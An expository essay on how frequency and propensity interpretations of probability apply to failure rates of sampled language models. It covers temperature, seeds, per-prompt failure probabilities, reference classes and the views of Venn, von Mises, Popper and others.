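# Propensity and frequency interpretations of failure probabilities for sampled language models

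## How a language model samples an answer, and what "once per million uses" leaves open

A failure rate is how often a system does something it should not do. Engineers quote such rates for aircraft parts and hard disks, and AI developers now quote them for language models, which write text in reply to a prompt and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model might fail by giving a working recipe for a bomb, inventing a drug dose or deleting a file. "This model fails once per million uses" can mean two different things. It can describe the fraction of failures among a great many uses, or a tendency that is present each time somebody uses the model. Philosophers have argued for well over a century about what a probability describes, mostly using examples such as coins, dice and radioactive atoms.

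Language models are an odd new example because they pick words at random, yet anyone who fixes the prompt and the random number generator's starting number gets the same answer every time. Both facts follow from how a model produces text.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. The vocabulary of possible tokens is finite, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain in a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. Given the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call these raw scores logits. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

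$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can change. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the scaled logits and concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits, while raising it spreads the probability more evenly.

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens is about to produce the first token of its reply to someone who asked how to get into a neighbour's locked house. The logits are 2 for "Sorry", 1 for "That" and 0 for "Sure". At T = 1, their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, and dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities. At T = 0.5, dividing the logits by T doubles them to 4, 2 and 0, so the exponentials become 54.598, 7.389 and 1, which sum to 62.987.

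| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| That | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Sure | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The chance that a reply opens with "Sure" has dropped by more than a factor of five, even though the model's weights (the learned numbers it uses to compute its scores) are unchanged.

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead always takes the token with the highest score. Answers from chatbots on shared servers can still vary, because server load slightly alters the arithmetic (Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). Other settings trim the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Trimming matters a good deal for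 rare failures, because if every bad answer to a prompt needs a token that trimming removes, the probability of failure on that prompt is exactly zero. Lowering the temperature to another positive value could not achieve this.

The sampler then lays the three probabilities end to end along the line from 0 to 1. At T = 1, "Sorry" occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.665, "That" runs from there to 0.910, and "Sure" has the rest. A random number generator supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the token whose stretch contains it becomes the next token. A draw of 0.95 gives "Sure". At T = 0.5 the same draw gives "That", whose stretch now runs from 0.867 to 0.984.

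The software appends the token to the text, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and the generator supplies another number. These steps repeat until the software draws a special token that ends the answer. Each token affects the scores for the next one, so a single early draw can change the rest of the answer. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use this product to set up their study of very unlikely outputs in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. There are too many possible answers to list and check one by one. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

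### What the seed fixes

The generator is pseudo-random, meaning it is a deterministic algorithm whose numbers behave like random ones for practical purposes. It starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same draws in the same order.

Hydari and Iqbal use this to build a short proof by induction. Suppose two copies of a model have the same text in front of them and their random number generators are in the same state. Both copies compute the same probabilities (provided the hardware does the arithmetic identically) and both generators supply the same draw, so both runs add the same token. The texts are then still equal and both generators have moved on by one step, so the same argument applies to every later token. The tutorial includes a script that demonstrates this with GPT-2, a small and very old OpenAI model. It loads two copies, gives both the same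 prompt and seed, and samples 40 tokens from each at a temperature of 0.8. The two texts match token for token. Sending the prompt again without resetting the generator will usually produce a different text, because the generator has moved on to later draws.

With the model and its settings held fixed, the output is a function of the prompt and the seed, f(prompt, seed). Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) use the same fact to compare models fairly in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. In their formal model, the language model, the prompt and the values of the random noise together determine the answer and its score. They therefore run the competing models on the same seed, so that no model gets luckier draws than another.

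From here on, a "use" means one prompt answered once, with one seed. Each use either fails or doesn't, so the one-in-a-million figure must come from something other than the outcome of a single use.

### From one prompt to an average

The per-prompt failure probability, p(x), is the probability that an answer to a prompt x is a failure, given the model and its sampling settings. In principle, one could compute it by adding up the probabilities of all the failing answers. To a very good approximation, it is also the share of seeds that lead to a failure on x. If seeds are 64-bit numbers, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 of them, so a p(x) of one in a million means that about 18 trillion seeds lead to a failure. At temperature zero the seed makes no difference, so p(x) can only be 0 or 1.

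Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, call the same quantity a latent failure probability because nobody observes it directly. Evaluators have to estimate it, either by running the prompt repeatedly or by more sophisticated methods. A prompt that has produced five good answers out of five may still have a p(x) well above zero.

People rarely quote p(x) for one prompt, though. They quote an average, and an average needs a prompt distribution: a mix of prompts with a weight D(x) for each, such as one month of real traffic. The average failure rate is the mean of p(x) over that mix:

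$$r = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) includes a small worked case with 90 prompts and 9,000 answers per model. It takes the unweighted mean of the 90 per-prompt failure rates, so every prompt counts equally regardless of how often, if ever, real users send something like it.

An average throws information away, and here it throws away quite a lot. Imagine three models, all of which fail once per million uses.

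| Model | Share of prompts on which it can fail | p(x) on those prompts | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all of them | 1/1,000,000 | 1 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000 |
| B | 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 1/1,000,000 × 1 = 1/1,000,000 |
| C | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000 |

Model A fails once in a million tries on every prompt. Model B fails every time on one prompt in a million and never on the others. Model C fails once in a thousand tries on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. A company that answers a million varied prompts a day expects one failure a day from any of the three. For someone who sends the same prompt every day, the failure rate is one in a million with Model A. With Model B, it is either zero or 100%, depending on the prompt, and with Model C it is either zero or one in a thousand.

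Real models look most like Model C. Broadwater and Broadwater tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a set of test questions about harmful requests. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of answers were unsafe and 771 prompts failed at least once. In a separate run with 150 answers per prompt, 7.54% of answers were unsafe, but 1,554 prompts failed at least once. If Qwen had been like Model A, with p(x) at 7.5% for every prompt, about 1,840 prompts should have failed at least once in five tries, and practically all 5,694 in 150. If it had been like Model B, with prompts that fail always or never, about 427 prompts would have failed in both runs.

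### Two readings of the number, and a third use of a word

On a frequency reading, "one in a million" describes a collection of uses. It is either the fraction of actual uses that failed (the finite frequency) or the value that fraction would approach if uses continued without end (the limiting frequency). It applies to a single use only as a member of that collection.

On a propensity reading, "once per million uses" describes the tendency of the generating conditions (here the weights, the prompt, the temperature and the sampling rule) to produce failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* distinguishes long-run propensity theories, in which this is a tendency to produce a certain frequency over many repetitions, from single-case propensity theories, in which it is a tendency to produce a particular result on one occasion.

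People who test AI systems also say "propensity", but mostly to contrast it with capability, which is not how philosophers use the word. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally define a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. They list 28 propensities, including risk aversion, altruism and narcissism, and score a model on each from −3 to +3, so the scores are not probabilities. *PropensityBench*, a test of whether models misuse dangerous tools, defines propensity more narrowly, as the likelihood that a model pursues harmful actions if it has the power to. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for using such terms interchangeably and confusing them with test scores. Their own definition is closer to the philosophers' because they treat a propensity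 as a disposition and express it as the probability of a behaviour in a given context, but they reserve the word for behaviour that varies with incentives. In the philosophical sense, a model can have a propensity of one in a million to misspell "Wednesday" without any incentive or inclination to misbehave.

### What the claim leaves open

On either interpretation, "once per million uses" is incomplete, and the largest gap is usually the mix of prompts. The same model can fail once in a million times on office correspondence and once in fifty on prompts that experts wrote to break it. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety tests give little evidence about how often a behaviour will occur in real use, because the test prompts cover too little, do not resemble real traffic and are easy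 to recognise as tests. They instead take real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. Even with realistic prompts, failure rates in one set of conversations only roughly predict those in another. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compared failure rates on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with the rates in its own traffic. It considered the match surprisingly good, with 95% of the predictions falling within 1.04 orders of magnitude, a factor of about eleven. With an error of that size, a predicted rate of one in a million could mean an actual rate anywhere from one in 11 million to one in 91,000.

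Sampling settings also affect the failure rate, in ways that are harder to predict than the toy example suggests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that failures of a small Gemma model rose from about 5.4% of answers at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four small models at four temperatures, with five seeds each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different verdicts in different runs. Yet the models complied least often at the highest temperature, in 3.0% of answers, and Larsen suspects this is because the text was less coherent. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without its temperature and sampling rule, and one can't assume that a lower temperature is safer.

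"Once per million uses" leaves open how many uses the estimate is based on and how many are still to come. One failure in a million uses and fifty in fifty million give the same fraction, but the second count is much better evidence. The expected number of failures is the rate times the number of uses, so a billion uses of Model A should produce about a thousand failures. This is why Dorman and colleagues expect events that no tester saw to become prominent once a model is in wide use. The phrase also leaves open what counts as one use. An AI agent may call the model 200 times during a task, and if each call is a use with Model A's failure probability, roughly one task in 5,000 contains a failure.

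Finally, a measured failure rate depends on what is judged to be a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports that GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers at temperature 0 and that a Gemma model almost never did, so the comparison between them depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure. The judge is usually another language model, because nobody can read a million answers, and judges disagree. When Larsen had two of them label one model's answers, 32% of prompts got inconsistent verdicts by one judge's labels and 27.3% by the other's. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, one of the two graded 200 answers by hand, and their automated judge agreed on 80% of them. That may be accurate enough to measure a failure rate of 7.5%, but it is far too inaccurate for a rate of one in a million. Even a much better judge that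 wrongly flagged only one good answer in a thousand would raise about a thousand false alarms in a million uses of Model A, B or C, against one real failure on average, so a raw count of flagged answers would put the failure rate about a thousand times too high.

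## Reading the rate as a frequency over many uses

The frequency theory holds that the probability of a failure is the frequency of failures. The Victorian logician John Venn came to this view by thinking about collections whose members are unpredictable individually but regular in large numbers. Nobody can tell how long a particular child will live, but the average lifespan of a hundred thousand children hardly differs from that of the next hundred thousand. Discussing the proportion of boys and girls among births, Venn concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In the twentieth century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and the mathematician Richard von Mises developed versions of the theory based on infinite sequences.

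### Counting the uses that actually happen

The simplest version of this reading is the finite frequency, which for a language model is the share of its uses between release and retirement that end in failure. A model that answers 50 million prompts and fails on 43 of them has a failure probability of 0.86 per million. Anyone with a complete log and a reliable way to identify failures could calculate this without assuming anything about randomness, and 43 is also the figure that matters to whoever has to pay compensation. But nobody can know the finite frequency before the last use, so a claim of "once per million uses" made on the day of release is a forecast.

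Alan Hájek, who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry, gives fifteen arguments against finite frequencies in *“Mises redux” — Redux* (1996) and fifteen against limiting frequencies in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009). The best known concerns the single case. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair or bent it is. If a failure probability is a finite frequency, then a model that answers one prompt before its developer withdraws it has a failure probability of 0 or 1, even if it is Model A, which fails once in a million tries on every prompt, and a model that nobody uses has no failure probability.

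A larger number of uses doesn't remove the difficulties with treating a failure probability as a finite frequency. Finite frequencies come in steps of one divided by the number of uses. Under this reading, a model retired after 300,000 uses can't have a failure probability of one in a million, because the two lowest possible values are zero and one in 300,000. Even over 50 million uses, Model A would produce exactly 50 failures only about 6% of the time. A company could also lower the probability by choosing when to retire the model. Model A has a 13.5% chance of getting through two million uses without a failure, and if the company retired it at that point, its failure probability would be zero.

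A finite frequentist can accept all of this. On this view, the rate records what happened, so zero is correct for a model that never failed, and anyone who says the model was "really" riskier must explain what other quantity they mean. This position is sensible for a retired model with a long log. It works much less well for a model about to be released, because a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard wants to know what the model would do over many more uses than have happened so far. The frequentist could instead count a rarely used model together with others of the same family, but the resulting rate would describe the family rather than that model.

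### An endless stream of uses

Reichenbach and von Mises let the number of uses grow without end. If $F_n$ is the number of failures among the first $n$ uses, the probability of failure is the limiting frequency:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{F_n}{n}$$

For the limit to be one in a million, for every margin around that value, however small, the running fraction must stay inside the margin from some point on. Since no model will answer prompts forever, the claim is hypothetical, and it assumes that the prompts would keep coming from the same traffic.

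If the mix of prompts isn't fixed, the running fraction of failures may have no limit. Suppose a model fails ten times per million on coding prompts and never on other prompts. Suppose also that the two kinds arrive in alternating blocks, each ten times as long as the one before. The running fraction is then about 9.1 per million at the end of each coding block and about 0.9 per million at the end of the next block, and it keeps swinging between these values forever. Reichenbach excluded sequences like this.

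Von Mises wanted to exclude more. In a 1940 lecture, *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he contrasted games of chance with regular sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. That sequence has a perfectly good limit of one half, but a gambler who noticed the pattern would never lose a bet. Von Mises used the word "collective" for a sequence that meets two conditions:

1. The relative frequency of each result has a limit.
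2. The limit stays the same in every infinite subsequence that somebody picks out by a place selection.

A place selection is a rule for keeping or discarding each result based only on its position and the results before it. "Keep every second result" and "keep each result that follows two failures" are both place selections. A gambler who chooses when to bet is also applying one, so the second condition in effect rules out successful gambling systems.

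A real log of model uses can easily break the second condition. For example, a customer might resend the same prompt half the time after a bad answer. If we keep only the uses that come straight after a failure, Model A still fails once in a million times, but Model B fails about half the time, because it always fails on its few bad prompts. Model B's log may have a stable failure rate, but it isn't a collective. In the closing pages of *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, von Mises wrote that statistics on deaths and suicides were not collectives as they stood, but that he had found ways to reduce them to collectives. An evaluator can do something similar by drawing each prompt afresh from a fixed distribution, which breaks up the runs of repeated prompts. Models A, B and C then all produce collectives with the same limit.

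The per-prompt failure probability also fits von Mises's theory. One of his basic operations, partitioning, keeps only the elements of a collective that have a chosen property. If the log records the prompt with each outcome, one can keep only the answers to a prompt x, and the limiting frequency of failure among them is p(x). For one of Model B's bad prompts, the resulting infinite sequence consists entirely of failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a constant sequence trivially satisfies the randomness condition, although it doesn't look random at all.

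Pseudo-random sampling raises a more technical difficulty. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church defined place selections precisely by requiring, in effect, that a computer could carry out the rule. In many test runs, a program also supplies the prompts and seeds. A computer could then run the model in advance for position n and keep that use only if the answer will be a failure. This rule depends only on the position, so it counts as a place selection. Every use it keeps is a failure, so the test run is not a collective by Church's standard.

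The frequentist can answer this objection by restricting which place selections count. As von Mises explained in his lecture, Abraham Wald and Arthur Copeland had shown that for any countable list of place selections, there are sequences whose frequencies stay the same under every selection on the list. An evaluator can therefore leave out rules that rerun the model, arguing that no customer uses such a rule to decide when to send a prompt. Engineers had a related argument about whether ordinary deterministic software can have a failure probability at all.

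### Objections to the limit

A limiting frequency depends on the order of the sequence. When the whole numbers are listed in the usual order, the fraction that are even approaches a half. If they are listed as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, the fraction approaches a quarter, although the list still contains every number exactly once. Hájek uses this as an objection to limiting frequencies in general. Any endless log with infinitely many failures and infinitely many good answers can be reordered in the same way, so putting a failure in every second place of Model A's log would give the model a failure rate of 50%.

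The frequentist can reply that nobody could carry out this shuffle without first looking at which answers failed, which place selections rule out. Hájek answers that several orders may be equally natural. He imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that shunts back and forth, so that the tosses have one order in time and another along the track. A busy chatbot has thousands of answers in progress at once, and its log could list them by starting time or finishing time. These two orders give the same limit if there is a cap on how long an answer takes and on how many prompts arrive in that time, because each answer then moves only a limited number of places. But sorting by subject can change the limit for Models B and C, though not for Model A. If an endless log puts all the coding prompts first, for example, the poetry prompts never appear.

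Hájek also doubts that there is any fact about what an endless sequence would contain. Tossing the coin in his pocket forever would require a coin that never wears out and an endless supply of people to toss it. Von Mises had answered a similar complaint in his lecture by comparing collectives to straight lines. Every real straight line is finite, yet geometry uses infinite ones and no one objects. This is a good defence of using infinite sequences in mathematics, but a weaker one of using them to define probability, because a real stick has a length of its own, whereas a finite log of outputs has no probability of its own on von Mises's theory.

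An endless run is easier to imagine for a language model than for a coin, because the model's weights don't wear out and there are only finitely many seeds. For a fixed prompt, the share of seeds that lead to a failure is a fact about the software, even if nobody ever tries them. A frequentist can say that the failure rate in an endless run would approach that share if the run drew all seeds equally often. But this is a share of possible seeds, not a frequency of uses, so it is closer to the older classical theory of probability, which counts equally possible cases. There is also no comparable fact about which prompts users would send, since nobody knows what people would ask a chatbot centuries from now, let alone forever.

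Even an endless run could be misleading, since a fair coin could land heads every time. A model with 18 trillion failing seeds could run forever without drawing one of them, and its limiting frequency of failure would be zero. Most mathematicians would reply that such runs have probability zero. Von Mises thought this reply got the order wrong, because we must choose a measure, which assigns probabilities to sets of sequences, before we can say which sets have measure zero. He preferred to assume the limit from the start. On his view, if a die never lands on six in an endless series of throws, its probability of landing on six is zero, and the model that never fails has a failure probability of zero.

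For testers, the most important objection is that no finite test constrains the limit. A billion uses without a failure are logically compatible with a limiting failure rate of one half, because the first billion terms make no difference to a limit. Frequentists have to assume that the part of the sequence they have seen resembles the rest. Von Mises based this assumption on experience, since frequencies in games of chance do stabilize. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, a recent reply to Hájek, treats the limit as an inexact description of real sequences. "Once per million uses" would then mean that very long runs have a failure rate close to one in a million, and nobody would need to believe in an endless run. Most engineers probably already understand such figures this way, though it leaves open how long a run must be and how close its failure rate must be to the stated figure.

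Another objection is that limiting frequencies can violate countable additivity, the rule in standard probability theory that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. If every prompt in an endless stream were different, each would have a limiting frequency of zero, yet together they would make up the whole stream, which has a frequency of one. This is a minor problem for real models, because their limit on prompt length leaves only finitely many possible prompts.

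### One failure, three rates

Someone also has to decide which uses to count. Suppose a chatbot answers a million prompts in a month and fails once, when a programmer named Ana asks for help tidying a folder and receives a command that deletes her project. Here are three ways to count that failure, with invented numbers.

| Reference class | Uses in the month | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
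| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Coding prompts | 50,000 | 1 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Ana's prompts | 200 | 1 | 1 in 200 |

All three rates are correct, and they differ by a factor of up to 5,000. The frequency theory gives no single probability that the chatbot will fail Ana, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Hájek's example is his probability of living to 80, which depends on whether one counts him among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors.

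Venn advised choosing the narrowest class that still contains enough cases. Ana's next prompt will probably resemble her last 200 more than the company's million. But one failure in 200 gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 8,000 to one in 36. If she narrows the class further, to the exact prompt that went wrong, she has one failure in one use and faces the problem of the single case again.

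Another flaw in the third row is that Ana's prompts were picked out because the failure happened there. If every user sent 200 prompts, the chatbot had 5,000 users that month. Even if it were Model A, with the same tiny risk for everybody, one failure would have given somebody a record of one in 200. The coding figure has the same flaw if nobody thought of separating out coding prompts until one failed. It is fairer to choose the class first and then count new uses. If coding prompts keep failing about once in 50,000 uses over the following year while other prompts hardly ever fail, the company has good reason to quote a separate rate for coding.

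Sometimes two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Venn imagined that nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. We can't tell from these figures whether an English person with consumption should go. In the same way, if a chatbot fails on one in 1,000 Welsh prompts and one in 50,000 coding prompts, its failure rate on coding prompts in Welsh could be either of these or another number. Reichenbach thought the only remedy was to collect statistics on the overlap.

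A language model at least provides a natural place to stop narrowing the reference class. Once the prompt and settings are fixed, only the seed varies, and the limiting frequency is p(x). Dividing these uses further by customer or day of the week makes no difference as long as the model receives exactly the same input. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) considers a stricter ideal, in which no way of dividing a class would reveal a part with a different rate. Nobody can verify this from finite data, and a fixed prompt does not meet it if uses can be divided by seed, because each seed either always fails or never does. Stopping at the prompt is still reasonable for someone who has no idea which seed comes next.

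Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that others besides frequentists must make such choices. Anyone who prefers to speak of a set-up's tendency must decide which features belong to the set-up.

### What a user can ask about the next answer

Ana wants to know about the next answer in particular, and von Mises would have refused to give her a probability for it. In his lecture he insisted that an event never has a probability by itself, only as an element of a well-defined sequence, and that the same event can have different probabilities in different sequences. In his book he wrote that "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". Yap (2022), in a paper for statistics teachers, recalls his maxim "first the collective, then the probability" and discusses a Mr. X who belongs to a group with a death rate of 0.011. Yap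 argues that the death rate of a different group may be no closer to Mr. X's own probability of death, largely because that probability is hard to define.

Von Mises did not mind people using "probability" more loosely in conversation. He compared the word to "energy", which has a precise meaning in physics and many others outside it. He limited his theory to repeated events and declined to apply it to questions such as whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth.

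Critics think this ignores the problem of the single case instead of solving it. Hájek adds that von Mises understated how much he was giving up. Collectives are infinite, so strictly speaking a group of a million people has no probability of death either. A company that asks about tomorrow's million uses is therefore in the same position as Ana.

A frequentist can still tell the company how often to expect days with failures. In his lecture, von Mises took an endless sequence of single games, grouped it into sets of three, and derived the frequency of won sets from the frequency of won games. A frequentist can likewise group an endless stream of fresh prompts into days of a million uses. With any of Models A, B and C, about 37% of days have no failures, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. These percentages describe an endless sequence of days, but a company that expects to be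 in business for years can use them to plan its support staff.

Ana can use a rate to decide how confident to be by following a rule that the Encyclopedia calls the Principle of Direct Probability. If all she knows is that an event has a relative frequency of x in a suitable reference class, she should be confident to degree x that it will happen. If she settles on coding prompts, she should treat the next answer as having a one-in-50,000 risk of failure. That number measures her confidence given what she knows, and it should change if she learns, for example, that the chatbot fails mostly on prompts about deleting files. The rule does not specify which class is suitable. Karl Popper eventually gave up the frequency theory because of single cases like this one, after imagining a few throws of a fair die in the middle of a long series with a loaded one.

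## Reading the rate as a tendency of the sampling set-up

In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, drafted in the 1950s, Popper (1996) still considered the frequency theory consistent and workable, despite the usual objections. His difficulty was with the probabilities of single events, which physicists often discuss. When they give a particular radium atom a one-in-two probability of decaying within 1,600 years, they seem to be describing that atom and its circumstances, whatever other atoms do. In papers of 1957 and 1959, he proposed that a probability is a propensity, meaning a tendency of an experimental set-up to produce a certain kind of result.

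The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had a similar idea in 1910, when he wrote that a die has a "would-be", much as a person has a habit (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Peirce took this to be a property of the die itself, whereas Popper attributed the propensity to the whole arrangement for throwing it. For a language model, Peirce's version would put the tendency to fail in the weights, and Popper's would put it in the weights, prompt, temperature and sampling rule together. Popper's version fits better, because changing the temperature alone made the three-token model open its reply about the neighbour's locked house with "Sure" much less often.

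### A fair die in a loaded run

Popper imagines a loaded die that lands on six in a quarter of a very long series of throws. Somewhere in the series, somebody swaps in a fair die for two or three throws. The probability of a six on those throws is surely 1/6, yet they belong to a series in which the frequency of sixes is 1/4, and three throws are too few to change that.

A frequentist can answer that the three throws of the fair die also belong to a second sequence, made up only of throws of a fair die, where the frequency of sixes is 1/6. Popper admits he would once have said this. But the second sequence is mostly imaginary. The actual series contains only three of its throws, and the frequency of sixes among three throws cannot be 1/6. The only reason to prefer the imaginary sequence to the real one is that a fair die produced these throws.

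Popper also rejects the view that 1/6 merely expresses our special information about the three throws, because we may not know which throws they are. A gambler who has to bet on the whole series should then bet on each throw at odds close to 1/4, while still maintaining that three of the throws, wherever they are, have a probability of 1/6. So 1/6 can't be the gambler's betting rate.

The same thing can happen on a server. Suppose a company answers the locked-house prompt a million times at a temperature of 0.5 and counts every answer that opens with "Sure" as a failure. About 15,900 answers, or 1.6%, fail. During the run, a faulty update raises the temperature to 1 for three answers. Each of those has a 9.0% probability of failure, more than five times the probability for the others. This would be hard to detect from the outcomes, since there is a 75% chance that none of the three fails,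 and they can change the overall frequency by at most three in a million. An engineer who discovered the faulty update would still conclude that three customers had run a higher risk, even without knowing which three.

To get these cases right, the frequentist has to require that a sequence come from repetitions of the same conditions, which Popper calls generating conditions. He thinks most frequentists had always assumed this. But the frequency theory treats probability as a property of the sequence, and this requirement makes it a property of the conditions instead. A single event can then have a probability even if those conditions occur only once, so a model that answers only one prompt still has an ordinary failure probability.

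A frequentist could accept the requirement but still define the probability as the frequency in the endless sequence that the conditions would generate. Popper replies that conditions which would generate a certain frequency thereby have a disposition to generate it, and that this disposition is all he means by a propensity. The two positions differ on a model that runs forever without drawing any of its failing seeds. The frequentist has to give it a failure probability of zero, whereas a propensity theorist could say that the probability was above zero and the users were lucky.

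### Long runs, single answers and the state of the world

Philosophers who accepted propensities soon disagreed about what these tendencies produce. Gillies (2000), in *Varieties of propensity*, argues for a long-run theory, in which repeatable conditions tend to produce frequencies close to the probabilities over a long series of repetitions. For Model A, this means that if somebody repeats a prompt often enough, about one answer in a million will fail. A billion repetitions have about a 99.8% chance of producing between 900 and 1,100 failures. The tendency to produce a frequency near one in a million is therefore very strong, although the frequency itself is tiny. The tendency hardly shows in a run of only a million, which often contains no failures.

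Gillies wants claims about propensities to be testable. If Model A failed 5,000 times in a billion uses, everyone would reject the claim that it fails once per million. But his long-run theory gives no objective probability for the next answer, so Ana, the programmer who lost her project to a chatbot's command, would have to treat any number for her next prompt as a degree of belief. Suárez (2014), in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, finds this position unstable. He asks why the theory should mention a sequence at all if the conditions determine the probability.

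In 1973 the philosopher Ronald Giere attributed propensities to single trials rather than to sequences of trials. On his theory, Model A has a tendency of strength one in a million to fail each time somebody uses it. Hugh Mellor, another single-case theorist, approached propensities through rational belief. If the propensity of failure on Ana's prompt is one in 50,000, her degree of belief that the answer will fail should also be one in 50,000. James Fetzer held that a single-case propensity depends on all the causally relevant conditions and on nothing else. For a chatbot, these include the earlier conversation and any hidden instructions from the company, since the model receives both as text. The day of the week is normally irrelevant, but it could matter if the hidden instructions include the date.

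Gillies objects that single-case claims are metaphysical, because any sequence of outcomes is compatible with any single-case propensity strictly between 0 and 1. This objection is weaker for sampled models. If each answer to a fixed prompt has the same propensity to fail and the draws are independent, the single-case theory predicts the same range of 900 to 1,100 failures in a billion uses. The Encyclopedia notes that in nature we can only assume that trials are alike and independent. An evaluator can do more than assume this, by holding the prompt and settings fixed and drawing a fresh seed each time.

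In a 1990 book, the later Popper described propensities as properties of the whole physical situation. Humphreys's *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances* quotes David Miller's version, in which the propensity of an event is the world's tendency at one time to develop into a world where the event happens later. On these views, when Ana presses Enter, the state of the world includes the state of the random number generator, so the propensity of failure may already be 0 or 1 (whether determinism removes propensities is a separate question). No two uses share the whole state of the world, so a test also could never repeat the conditions exactly. A theory like Fetzer's, which counts only the conditions that make a difference, is much easier to use for testing.

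Miller was not fully committed to the propensity interpretation. In *Single-case probabilities* (1991), he called it the only existing objective account that made proper sense of single cases, but then outlined a rival.

### Probabilities that the machine computes

People infer the probability of a six from a die's symmetry or from many throws. A language model is different because it computes a probability for every possible next token before the sampler draws one. Once we have decided which answers count as failures, these numbers determine p(x), which is the total probability of all the failing answers:

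$$p(x)=\sum_{y\in F}\ \prod_{t} P(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here F is the set of failing answers, and $y_t$ is the token at position t of an answer y.

Suppose the locked-house model runs at a temperature of 1, and an answer fails if it explains how to pick the lock. Suppose also that the continuations that do so have a total probability of 0.2 after "Sure", 0.01 after "That" (as in "That depends") and 0 after "Sorry". Then p(x) is 0.090 × 0.2 + 0.245 × 0.01, or about 2.0%. We can calculate this without generating any answers. A real model's p(x) also has a definite value before anyone runs a test, even though evaluators can only estimate it.

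These numbers describe the outcomes only if the sampler uses them. At temperature zero, the model still produces the same logits, and applying softmax to them at T = 1 would still give 9.0% for "Sure", but the software would choose "Sorry" every time. This is another reason to attribute the propensity to the whole set-up.

The sampler also needs random draws that are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Popper argues similarly that counting cases, as the classical theory of probability does, is not enough unless each case has an equal tendency to occur. Suppes (1974), in *Popper's Analysis of Probability in Quantum Mechanics*, thinks this is unfair to the classical theory, which treats cases alike because we see no reason to distinguish them. We sometimes do have a good reason to distinguish seeds, since programmers often type 42 when software asks for one. If every tester did so, the share of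 all possible seeds that lead to a failure would be a poor guide to what the testers would see.

### Is "propensity" only a new word?

Popper expected frequentists to complain that "propensity" adds only a new word and a metaphor of striving. He answered by comparing propensities to forces, which are also invisible. Physicists use forces to explain the accelerations they observe, and propensities explain observed frequencies in the same way.

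Suppes liked the intuition but thought propensities compared poorly with Newtonian forces. Forces obey explicit laws, such as the rule for adding them and the rule that two particles exert equal and opposite forces on each other, but Suppes could find no such laws for propensities beyond the ordinary rules of probability. He also wanted a proof that propensities satisfy the standard axioms. Such proofs exist for classical probabilities, limiting frequencies and suitably consistent degrees of belief, but Popper had not defined propensities precisely enough to prove anything about them. Other critics cited in the Encyclopedia compare propensities to the "dormitive virtue" of Molière's doctor, who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. Christopher Hitchcock adds that no investigation could establish whether propensities are non-negative or additive.

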